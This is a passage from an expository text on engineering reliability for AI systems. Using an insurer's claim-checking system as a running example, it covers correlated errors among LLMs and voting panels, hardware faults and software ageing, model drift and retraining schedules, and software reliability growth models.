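In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence decision. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, which ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

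Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. But 1,255 of the inputs made more than one program fail, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently, and two inputs made eight programs fail. About half the faults involved two or more programs. For example, several programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was not to blame and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

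They concluded that the gain from multiple versions may be smaller than the theory predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

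Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from groups in which two better programs could outvote one very poor program, which accounted for over half of all the failures. The share with no failures rose only from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. In this experiment, voting gave poor protection against mistakes that many programs made.

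### Errors that language models share

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so there is reason to expect their errors to overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

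That figure describes which wrong answer the models choose, not how often they are wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured shared errors among models judging which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always err together.

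If two judges have the same error rate q and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is q + ρ(1 − q). With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, that chance is about 60%. The insurer's hypothetical checker is about as independent as these judges were, although nobody knows whether insurance claims would produce the same correlation.

Correlation also reduces the value of a large panel. If n models have an average correlation of ρ, their average error varies as much as that of

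n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this formula to a panel of nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did the same for rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

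| Panel | Average correlation | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 judges based on five small open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 3 frontier judges | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 30 estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 3 forecasting models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Mistakes in the answer key could inflate these correlations, because good models would all appear to fail on the same faulty question, but the effect seems small. When *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* removed the 5.5% of items that were suspect, its results changed little. Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for how hard each item was for weaker models, and the correlation between frontier judges barely changed on their main dataset.

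### When a vote is worse than its best member

A majority vote can fail more often than the best model on the panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a correct answer lost the vote when too few models gave it.

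*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests a vote among three models that read hazard warnings from pages about chemicals. On substances with several warnings, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69 and a small Qwen model in 30 of 70. Even if the two weaker models erred independently, both would fail in about 4% of runs and could then outvote the strongest. The actual vote failed in 1 of 70 runs. With only nine substances, the test is too small to show whether the vote is more or less reliable than the best model.

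They also allow for failure in the voter, meaning the software that combines the answers. If it fails with probability v, and the models outvote the truth with probability m, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)m.

The system fails at least as often as the voter, no matter how many models the insurer adds. In the chemical example, a voter that failed 5% of the time would cancel most of the vote's advantage over the middle model.

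### What kinds of diversity help

Pairing two different models reduces shared failures, but choosing them from different suppliers may add little further benefit. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran pairs of agents on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to the other. When both were copies of one Mistral model, each failed on nearly 40% of tasks, and both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Replacing one copy with another company's model reduced this overlap to 79%. Using a different model from the same company weakened the association between the agents' failures about as much, after adjusting for that model's higher failure rate. The pattern also appeared when the agents worked separately, although bad handoffs could explain some of the shared failures when they worked together.

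*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) likewise found that choosing a checker from another model family did not reduce shared errors. Its checkers helped most where their errors differed most from those of the model they replaced. Buyers would have to measure this difference because they cannot infer it from a brand name.

The benefit of using different models can also be hard to separate from the benefit of using a better one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs. Two reviews by the model that wrote the documents and programs found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

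Mixing strong and weak models has a similar drawback. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between frontier judges and small open-weight ones. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies.

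Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2023) list reasons why separately written programs fail together, including a common specification, common algorithms, common platforms and the difficulty of the problem. Changing the model leaves most of these causes in place. Littlewood and colleagues describe a more thorough approach, functional diversity, in which the parts use different inputs and principles. For example, an aircraft can estimate its speed with instruments that rely on different physical effects. The insurer could similarly use a conventional program that takes the policy dates straight from the database and blocks any payment for a loss outside them. A confusing letter from the claimant could mislead two language models but would not affect this program's comparison of dates.

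### Errors that pass from one part to another

The series rule also assumes that each part's failure rate stays the same inside the system. A model that is 99.99% accurate on clean text may do much worse on text from a poor document reader. The insurer should therefore test the model on the reader's real output, including its mistakes.

In a self-driving car, an error by the module that detects objects can cause errors in the module that tracks them. For field records with such dependence, Pan and colleagues recommend models with "triggering intensities", in which one failure temporarily raises the rate of others. In the simplest form, a module's long-run failure rate is

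its own base rate + Σ (failure rate of each upstream module × failures that each upstream failure triggers).

Suppose that detection fails 10 times per 1,000 miles and each failure triggers 0.3 tracking failures on average. If tracking also has a base rate of 2 failures per 1,000 miles, it fails 5 times in total over that distance. An engineer who looked only at the tracking log might spend months improving the tracker, although 60% of its failures come from detection.

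### Calculating without independence

An engineer can do without the independence assumption, at a price. For parts in series, whatever the dependence between them, the system's reliability is at least

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ − (n − 1).

Subtracting the sum of the parts' failure probabilities from one gives the lowest possible reliability for parts in series. For four parts that are each 99.99% reliable, this is 99.96%, almost the same as the product of their reliabilities. For four parts that are each 75% reliable, it is zero. Multiplying reliabilities is therefore safe enough for very reliable parts in series. High reliability doesn't make multiplying failure probabilities safe for parts in parallel, because if two models each miss 1 excluded claim in 100, the share that both miss can be anywhere from zero to 1 in 100.

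Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range by measuring how often parts succeed together. They consider every pattern of joint success that fits the measurements and report the lowest reliability among them. They tested this on four copies of a model that attempted the same 717 tasks. On 53% of the tasks, all four copies succeeded. Measurements of single copies and pairs gave a lower bound of 25%, and adding groups of three raised it to 41%.

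They warn against fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence instead. In a simulation where the fitted model was wrong in a way that pairs could not reveal, its supposedly cautious lower limit was valid 36% of the time with 250 tasks but only 1% with 2,000, because the extra data made the estimate more precise without correcting its error.

When the whole system can run, the simplest method is to run it and count its failures. The insurer can also measure the overlap between its models without running the checker on every claim. It could give the first model 10,000 excluded claims from past years, collect the 100 or so that the model misses, and show those to the checker. If the checker misses 60 of 100, the estimated overlap is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%.

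At extremely low failure rates even this becomes impractical, because the first model would miss too few claims. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence in that range. Redundancy may make such a system safer, but the system still needs the enormous tests described earlier.

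### Accelerators and silent faults

Classical methods still suit the hardware because it wears out. Language models usually run on accelerators, which are chips built for large amounts of arithmetic. Hong and colleagues divide hardware failures into hard failures, which persist, and transient failures, and list ageing, temperature and manufacturing variations among the causes.

When parts in series have constant failure rates, the system's failure rate is the sum of theirs. Suppose an accelerator fails on average once every 50,000 hours (about 5.7 years). A server that needs eight of them would stop about once every 260 days, and a training run that needs 10,000 at once would stop about every 5 hours.

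Spare machines help with hardware failures because one chip's failure does not normally cause another's, but the machines can still share a power supply, a network or a design flaw. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triple-redundant system. Engineers often allow for this with a beta factor, the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause. If each of two servers is down 0.1% of the time and a tenth of that comes from shared causes, both are down about 0.01% of the time, which is 100 times the figure for independent servers.

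Some hardware faults produce a wrong answer instead of a crash. Suppose that a chip stores a weight of 0.5 as a standard 32-bit number and a fault flips one bit. The effect depends on which bit it is:

- The last bit changes the weight to 0.50000006, which makes no practical difference.
- The lowest bit of the exponent doubles the weight to 1.
- The highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

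The enormous value will probably produce nonsense or an arithmetic error that software can detect. The doubled weight is more dangerous because nothing marks it as wrong, and the model still produces a fluent decision on the claim. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

The number of affected claims depends on where the fault occurs. A brief fault during a calculation may affect one claim. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every claim until the server reloads the weights, and a damaged arithmetic unit affects claims processed on that machine until somebody replaces it. Hong and colleagues cite research by Kundu and colleagues that connects bit flips to a model's accuracy. An engineer could use such a link to convert a hardware fault rate into a rate of wrong answers.

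An identical copy of the model helps detect hardware faults, though it can't catch the model's own mistakes. If two machines with the same weights disagree on a fixed set of test claims by more than normal rounding allows, at least one probably has a fault. The insurer can also check the stored weights against a checksum, a short number calculated from the original file. Loading a clean copy onto the server fixes a corrupted weight, but not a flaw from training.

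### Server processes that age

The software around a model can deteriorate as it runs, even though its code does not change. Engineers call this software ageing. A common cause is a memory leak, in which a program reserves memory for each request and fails to release all of it. If the insurer's server has 36 gigabytes to spare and loses 1 megabyte per claim, it will run out of memory after about 36,000 claims, or 18 days. The software's hazard rate rises as it would with wear, but a restart returns the process to its initial state.

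Littlewood and colleagues note that frequent restarts, or "software rejuvenation", can make unreliable software more reliable by clearing wrong values and unusual conditions from its memory. The insurer can schedule restarts using the same method as for choosing when to replace a pump. Suppose the time to a crash varies with the workload around that average of 18 days, and follows a Weibull distribution with a shape of 4 and a scale of 20 days. A crash causes two hours of downtime and a planned restart causes one minute.

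| Planned restarts | Average downtime in a 30-day month |
|---|---|
| None | 199 minutes |
| Every 7 days | 12 minutes |
| Every 5 days | 9 minutes |
| Every day | 30 minutes |

Daily restarts waste time because the process seldom crashes within a day of starting. The leak depends on the number of claims rather than the time elapsed, so the insurer should restart the process more often after a storm.

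### Adding up the wrong payments

The insurer can now estimate the failure rate of its whole system, not counting outages, which it reports separately as downtime. The estimate below assumes that a conventional rule check catches 80% of the excluded claims that both models miss.

| Cause of wrong payment | Wrong payments per 10,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Both models and the rule check miss an exclusion | 0.6 |
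| The document reader supplies the wrong policy number and no check notices | 0.2 |
| A silent hardware fault changes the decision | 0.01 |
| **Total** | **0.81** |

The total is below the target of 1, but without the rule check it would be 3.21. Adding the rows is safe even if the causes are related, because counting a claim with two causes twice can only make the sum too high. However, the sum includes only the causes that somebody thought of.

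An audit of the complete system can reveal causes of wrong payments that the estimate leaves out. The estimate predicts about 2.4 wrong payments in 30,000 randomly chosen claims. If the auditors found ten, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the insurer should look for a missing cause or for models that share more errors than it had measured.

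## Estimating how long an unchanged model stays fit for use

The insurer can restart a server process that leaks memory and replace a faulty chip. Neither repair helps once the claims, or the right decisions about them, have changed so much that the model no longer meets its target. Manufacturers plan replacements around the life of a component. The closest equivalent for a model with frozen weights is its useful life, the time until its performance under current conditions falls below a stated limit.

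Suppose the insurer fixes its document reader, and its system then makes 0.6 wrong payments per 10,000 claims. If that rate rises by 0.1 a month, it reaches the limit of 1 per 10,000 in month 4. With a limit of 2 per 10,000, the same system would last 14 months, so a figure for useful life means little unless the engineer also states the limit.

### How useful life differs from wear

An unchanged model becomes outdated because the conditions around it change, so heavy use does not shorten its life as it would a pump's. It becomes outdated at the same rate whether it processes 2,000 claims a day, processes 20, or sits in storage. The exception is when use changes those conditions, for example when fraudsters learn which claims the model approves.

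All copies of the insurer's model that receive the same kind of claims also reach the limit on the same day, whereas pumps from one batch fail at different ages, so a workshop can replace a few at a time. Engineers usually measure component lives by running a large batch and recording when each unit fails, but this doesn't work for the model because a thousand copies would give only one lifetime. To learn how much lifetimes vary, an engineer has to train versions at many different dates and see how long each one lasts.

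Unlike a worn bearing, a model can also recover. A model that exceeds its limit during the winter storms may be back within it by spring. The insurer must therefore decide whether a model's life ends in the first month over the limit or only after several in a row.

If the insurer rents its model from a provider, the provider may withdraw that version while it is still fit for use. A version withdrawn in month 3 has a useful life of at most three months, and the insurer needs to test a replacement before the withdrawal date.

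### Changed inputs and changed answers

The failure probability, given earlier as p = Σ Q(x) f(x), can change in two ways while the weights stay the same.

The mix of inputs, Q(x), can change, a change researchers call covariate shift. The model in the earlier storm example failed on 1 in 100 storm claims and 1 in 50,000 other claims. If storm claims grew from 2% to 4% of the total, its failure rate would rise from 2.2 to 4.2 per 10,000, even though it would be no worse at either kind of claim.

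The relation between inputs and correct answers can also change, which researchers call concept drift. Suppose the model learned from past decisions to approve claims for damage by hired bicycles, and the insurer stops covering that damage in April. The model will still approve a claim identical to one it correctly approved in March, so f(x) for these claims rises from 0 to 1.

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) adds a third type, label shift, in which some answers become more common than others. It notes that these types often occur together.

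If only the mix of claims has changed, the insurer can estimate its new overall failure rate by multiplying the existing failure rate for each kind of claim by that kind's new share and adding the results. If the correct answers have changed, its old audits are wrong for the affected claims, and somebody has to supply new answers before the model is retrained, because retraining on old decisions would teach it the old rule again.

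### Testing on later periods

To measure a model's decline, researchers train it on data up to one date, test it on every later period, and repeat this with other cutoff dates. A common mistake is to divide all the data into training and test sets at random. According to *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for studying changes in data, random splits can overstate robustness because they mix old and recent records.

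Another mistake is to test on only one later period. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021) tests a model that finds the names of people, places and organisations in tweets. It is scored by F1, which combines missed names and false detections into a number up to 100. The version trained on 2014 tweets scored 67.5 on tweets from 2015 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019, a rise of about 10 points. A version trained on 2018 tweets scored 80.0 on the 2019 tweets. A tester who had only the 2019 results might wrongly conclude that the older version had lost 2.2 points with age.

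The test year can be unusual. Twitter raised its length limit in late 2017, so later tweets were longer and contained more names. Agarwal and Nenkova therefore separate deterioration, the change in a fixed model's score over time, from adaptation, the gain from training on newer data. A model may still be fit for use but perform worse than a newly trained one. Other tasks showed both effects. The score of a model that assigned newspaper articles to sections fell from 84.2 to 78.2 over about 12 years, and a version trained on recent articles scored 86.6.

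An unchanged model's score also falls if later claims are harder. The insurer should still count the resulting wrong payments, because they cost the same whatever their cause. But if the new claims are harder for any model, retraining may not help much.

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, fixed the test period and varied the training period, so that differences in difficulty between test periods would not distort the comparison. For each test period, they calculate how far a model trained on another period falls behind one trained on the test period, plot this gap against the training date and fit a straight line. The average slope over all test periods is their temporal degradation score. A score of 5 means that performance falls by about 5 points for each year between training and testing.

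The yearly drop in score varied widely among eight language tasks. It was 7.72 points for identifying a politician's party from a tweet, 1.38 for summarising news, and 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. A party classifier trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on that year's tweets but 48.4 on those from 2020. Label shift caused part of this drop, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020.

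An owner who could tolerate a loss of 5 points would have to replace the party classifier after about 8 months. By the same arithmetic, the review model would last 19 years, but its data covered only seven years, and the link between age and loss was weak. The score also measures how much worse an old model performs than a new one. Because the new model's performance can change too, the score doesn't show when the old model will cross a fixed limit.

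### Shapes of decline in earlier studies

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard models: a linear model, two methods based on decision trees and a neural network. Their 32 datasets covered flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They chose data in which the quantity being predicted did not change abruptly. For each combination of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each deployment, they picked a random start date, trained the model on the previous year's data and tested it at a random age.

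Performance declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations. The error often grew slowly, but some models worked well for a long time and then deteriorated abruptly. In other cases, the typical error stayed low while the gap between good and bad results widened. Some errors rose and fell with the seasons, even when the original data had no visible seasonal pattern.

Vela and colleagues also plotted the probability that a model's error at a given age was less than twice its starting value. This probability resembles the survival function R(t), with simulated deployments in place of pumps, but unlike R(t), it can rise again if models recover.

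"Temporal quality degradation in AI models" concludes that data drift can trigger ageing but cannot entirely explain it. This goes too far if drift includes changes in the correct answers, because the average error of a model with fixed weights cannot change unless the inputs or their relation to the answers change. The paper's evidence does show that the same drift can affect models very differently. On one dataset, a neural network began to degrade after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear model stayed accurate. Measuring drift in the data is therefore not enough to predict how long a particular model will stay fit for use.

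Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) compared yearly and monthly decline in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*. Performance fell roughly in a straight line as the gap between training and test years grew. For the monthly comparison, they trained 58 versions of a small language model, each on news from a single month between 2012 and 2016, and tested every version on every month. Each version did best on its own month and relatively well on the same month in other years. An insurer that tested a model only on the anniversary of its training could miss a decline in between.

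How long a model stays fit for use also depends on the kind of text it handles. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how well language models predicted text published after their release. Performance declined on BBC news but stayed stable on new Wikipedia pages, nearly all of which dealt with historical subjects. Scientific papers became much easier to predict around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this was because people had started to write more like chatbots.

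The models in these studies are now old, so their rates of decline are a poor guide to those of current models. Current language models are also hard to test because the supplier may have trained the model on text from the "future" test period, which would make it seem to age more slowly than it does. Zhu and colleagues reduced this risk by starting each model's future period at its release date.

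### How the starting date changes the result

Holzinger and Colletti compared many types of neural network on three datasets spanning long periods. They trained each network on all data up to a given date and tested it on both earlier and later periods. They arranged the results in a grid, with a row for each training date and a column for each test period. They measured decay as the average score on the latest training period minus the average score on later periods.

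The longest collection contains 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, which the networks sort by sex. Convolutional networks, which detect small patterns anywhere in an image, lost about 14 percentage points of accuracy on later years, with the best versions starting at about 93%. The smallest multilayer perceptron, a network with no built-in assumptions about images, started at about 69% and lost only 7 points. Frozen encoders, which other developers had trained on large image collections, lost 8 to 10 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a network accurate in one period are often the first to become outdated.

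Averaged over all later years, however, the most accurate networks still did best. The largest convolutional network averaged 79.0% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the smallest perceptron. The model with the least decay would therefore have made more mistakes on average. The convolutional networks lost their lead only on the most distant years, when every network was close to guessing.

The averages for each type of network show that the order also depends on the training date. A negative loss means that the networks did better on later portraits.

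| Type of network | Later accuracy, trained to 1944 | Points lost, trained to 1944 | Later accuracy, trained to 1978 | Points lost, trained to 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 80.3% | 16.7 | 87.1% | −5.3 |
| Residual (a deeper convolutional type) | 82.0% | 16.2 | 88.0% | −1.4 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 70.0% | 12.4 | 79.0% | −4.8 |
| Vision transformer | 70.7% | 20.3 | 73.7% | −5.9 |
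| Frozen encoder | 67.2% | 21.4 | 70.6% | −4.4 |

With training up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost the most, contrary to the overall pattern. With training up to 1978, every type improved. The starting year seems to explain much of this difference. The largest convolutional network scored 97.1% on portraits from 1944 and 85.9% on those from 1978, so the 1978 portraits were harder than later ones. An average over many starting dates hides these differences. An engineer who tries only one date could conclude that models improve with age.

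The second collection contained Amazon product reviews from 2014 to 2023. Networks that read the words in order fitted the reviews most closely and lost the most accuracy over time, but on average they made smaller errors on later reviews than a simpler network that ignored word order. Among versions trained only on reviews from early 2014, several of the simpler networks eventually became more accurate than those that read the words in order. In the third collection, scientific abstracts sorted by subject, most networks lost only about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

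Decline can be much faster than in any of these collections. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports on a classifier that judged questions from the Stack Exchange forums. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, worse than guessing, after 52 weeks without retraining. Retraining every quarter kept performance much more stable.

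### The cost of a retraining interval

A company can retrain at fixed intervals, after an alarm about its inputs, or after a rise in observed errors. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the choice as a trade-off. If each retraining costs c and each error costs e, the total to minimise is

c × (number of retrainings) + e × (number of errors).

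If the number of errors per month rises steadily by g each month, the cheapest interval between new versions is about √(2c/(eg)) months, where c is the cost of a new version and e is the average cost of an error. The insurer handles 60,000 claims a month, so a monthly rise of 0.1 errors per 10,000 claims makes g equal to 0.6 wrong payments. If a wrong payment costs $2,500 on average, and training and testing a new version costs $48,000, the cheapest interval is 8 months, by which time the failure rate would be 1.4 per 10,000.

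The insurer's limit requires a replacement after 4 months. Retraining and the extra wrong payments would then cost $15,000 a month, compared with $12,000 for the 8-month interval. The stricter limit makes sense only if wrong payments also cause harm not counted in the $2,500, such as trouble with a regulator.

Few companies know how fast their models' errors will rise. Regol and colleagues therefore forecast the performance of existing and future models from a small number of past ones, and account for the forecast's uncertainty when deciding whether to retrain. Their method beat earlier ones on seven datasets. They found that methods that retrain whenever they detect drift work well when retraining is cheap but retrain far too often when it is expensive.

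### Fixed schedules and alarms based on errors

Retraining on a fixed schedule requires no alarm, but the schedule doesn't adjust to events. If the rules change the day after a retraining, the model stays outdated until the next one. If nothing changes, the company pays for a new version it didn't need and risks introducing new faults.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a schedule with retraining in response to each of two alarms based on observed errors. One alarm goes off when the recent error rate exceeds a threshold. The other, called ADWIN, goes off when a statistical test detects a change in the error rate. In the main simulation, 10,000 cases arrived in sequence, and the correct answers began to change halfway through. Each policy could retrain a simple linear model at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives the average accuracy after the change began, for models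 that stayed frozen between retrainings.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled retraining worked best when the change was sudden or gradual. The threshold policy reacted to random noise and used most of its retrainings before anything had changed. ADWIN often missed gradual change because the error rate never rose sharply enough to trigger it. The alarms did better when the correct answers switched back and forth every 1,000 cases, but the threshold policy's advantage over the schedule could have been due to chance.

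These results probably understate what a well-designed alarm can do. The alarm threshold was an error rate of 27%, but even scheduled retraining left an average error rate of about 30% after a sudden change, so the alarm may have kept sounding after a successful retraining. The retraining budget was also fixed, so early false alarms left fewer retrainings for later changes. A company that could pay for another retraining would lose money on a false alarm but could still respond to later changes.

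In one of Dasari's settings, the model was due for retraining every 500 cases, but training and installing a new version took 520. Since only one retraining could run at a time, the system skipped every other scheduled one. A company that plans monthly updates but needs five weeks to train and approve a version would have the same problem.

When the model learned from every case as it arrived, the choice of policy made no practical difference. But that model changes with each case, so it needs new evidence that it is reliable after every update. In the experiment, the correct answer also arrived immediately after each prediction, which rarely happens with loans or insurance.

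### Alarms based on inputs

An alarm on inputs compares new cases with the training data, so it can work before the correct answers are known. Its weakness is that a change in the inputs may be harmless. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained models on the earliest 60% of a set of card transactions and tested them on four later periods. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 input variables had changed significantly, but a classifier trained on known frauds did not perform significantly worse in any period. An alarm based on those input changes would have triggered four unnecessary retrainings.

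Sample size explains part of this result. Each period contained 59,054 transactions, and with that many cases a statistical test can detect differences too small to matter. An alarm should therefore depend on the size of a change as well as its statistical significance.

Ozechi also tested a detector that looks for unusual transactions without learning from known frauds. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 between the first and last periods. Fraud became somewhat rarer over that time, which tends to lower this score, but another measure of the detector's accuracy fell by 46%, probably too much for the rarity of fraud to explain fully. The same change in inputs did not harm one model but apparently harmed another, and an input alarm could not have detected the difference.

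Input alarms can also miss serious failures. When the insurer stops covering hired bicycles, the claims look the same as before, so the model makes wrong payments without triggering the alarm.

A company can combine the two kinds of alarm. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, did this for a model that predicts loan defaults, using 1.35 million loans and yearly tests from 2010 to 2018. Their policy allows a change only after the inputs have shifted. After a moderate shift, the model is recalibrated if its predicted probabilities have become inaccurate. Recalibration adjusts those probabilities without changing the order in which the model ranks borrowers by risk. After a severe shift, the model is retrained.

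| Policy | Average AUC | Retrainings | Recalibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0 | 9 |
| Combined alarms | 0.641 | 1 | 2 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 9 | 0 |

One well-timed retraining gave about 60% of the benefit of nine. But Rahman and Tabassum chose the alarm thresholds using results from the same nine years, so a company that had to set them in advance would probably do worse. They also assumed that the outcomes of one year's loans were available for the next year's decisions, but some loans take years to default.

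### Detecting the end of useful life

Monitoring outcomes is the most direct approach because it measures the quantity the limit applies to, but it can be very slow to detect decline when failures are rare. At 60,000 claims a month, the insurer's expected number of wrong payments rises from 3.6 at the start to 6 in month 4. If wrong payments are independent, a new system would have 6 or more in about 16% of months, so a single count of 6 is weak evidence of decline.

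Suppose the insurer sets its alarm at 8 wrong payments in a month. A new system would trigger it in 3% of months, and a system exactly at the limit in only 26%. As the failure rate rises, the alarm has about a one-in-three chance of sounding before month 4 and an 18% chance of not sounding through month 6. Clustered failures would make the count even harder to interpret, since one storm could cause eight wrong payments in a week.

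Counting over a longer period makes the result clearer but takes too long. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a steady rate of 1 per 10,000 from a steady rate of 0.6 per 10,000, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the insurer would need about 300,000 claims. That is five months of claims, which is longer than the system's useful life.

Wrong payments also take time to discover. Suppose the month 4 count does trigger the alarm, but auditors need two months to find all the wrong payments, and training and testing a new version takes another two. The old system would still be deciding claims in month 8, at 1.4 wrong payments per 10,000.

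Counting errors that occur more often than wrong payments can give an earlier warning. In the insurer example, the second model and rule check together stop about 26 of the first model's wrong approvals each month. If these rose in proportion to the wrong payments, they would reach 44 by month 4. An alarm set at 36 would have about a 90% chance of sounding that month, and would sound falsely in fewer than 5% of months for a new system. Staff would learn about these errors within days, because the checks catch them before payment. But this alarm would miss a new kind of error that gets past every check.

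The insurer should therefore not rely on an alarm to detect when the four months are over. It can train versions of the model on claims up to several past dates, test each version on the claims from the months that followed, and record when it crosses the limit. If most versions last at least four months, the insurer can schedule replacements every three months and keep the alarms for changes that do not appear in the past claims.

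## Tracking failures in service and judging repairs

When the insurer discovers a wrong payment, it looks for the cause, makes a change and goes on deciding claims. Unlike a pump that is never repaired, which can fail only once, a system that returns to work after each repair can fail repeatedly. Engineers call these failures recurrent events. They count N(t), the number of failures up to exposure t, and check whether failures become less frequent as repairs accumulate.

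### Counting failures against exposure

The usual model for recurrent events is the non-homogeneous Poisson process, in which the failure rate, λ(t), can change over time. *Modelling Open-Source Software Reliability Incorporating Swarm Intelligence-Based Techniques* (2024) gives the model's conditions. The failure count starts at zero, and the numbers of failures in separate periods are independent. In a very short interval Δt, the probability of one failure is about λ(t)Δt, and the probability of more than one is negligible.

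Let m(t) be the failure rate summed from 0 to t, which is the expected number of failures by then. The probability of exactly k failures is

m(t)^k × e^(−m(t)) / k!,

and the probability of no failure between t and t + u is exp(−[m(t + u) − m(t)]). If the rate is constant, this reduces to the exponential survival function.

The Poisson model also predicts how much the counts should vary, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. A system that averages 9 failures a month should have between 3 and 15 in most months. Wider variation suggests that failures cluster, or that the Poisson model leaves out something that affects the rate.

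### A model of reliability growth

A reliability growth model describes how the failure rate falls as developers repair faults. In the model that Goel and Okumoto proposed, the expected number of failures is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

*Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) defines a as the number of different faults testers would expect to find if they tested forever, and b as the rate at which they detect faults. The failure rate is λ(t) = ab × e^(−bt), which is b times the expected number of faults still in the program.

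Suppose a billing program starts with 40 faults, and each one causes a failure about once in 100,000 invoices. At first, the program fails 4 times per 10,000 invoices. After 100,000 invoices, its developers should have repaired about 25 faults, and the rate should be 1.5 per 10,000. After 300,000 invoices, about 2 faults remain, and the program has an 83% chance of processing the next 10,000 invoices without a failure.

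These forecasts assume that every failure comes from a fault in the program and that all faults are equally easy to find. They also assume that developers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure, that the repair adds no new faults, and that the program receives the same mix of inputs throughout.

Conventional software often violates these assumptions too. The IBM faults described earlier differed enormously in how often they appeared, and repairs sometimes fail. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which deals with outages of machine-learning services, describes a version that allows for failed repairs. Before the i-th failure, the rate is

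[K − p(i − 1)]λ,

where K is the initial number of faults and λ is the failure rate per fault. The paper calls p the probability of imperfect debugging, but the formula makes sense only if p is the probability that a repair works. If p is 0.8, 20 repairs to the billing program leave 24 faults instead of 20. Even this version cannot describe a repair that makes the program worse.

The Musa–Okumoto model drops the idea of a fixed number of faults. Its failure rate is

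λ(t) = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt),

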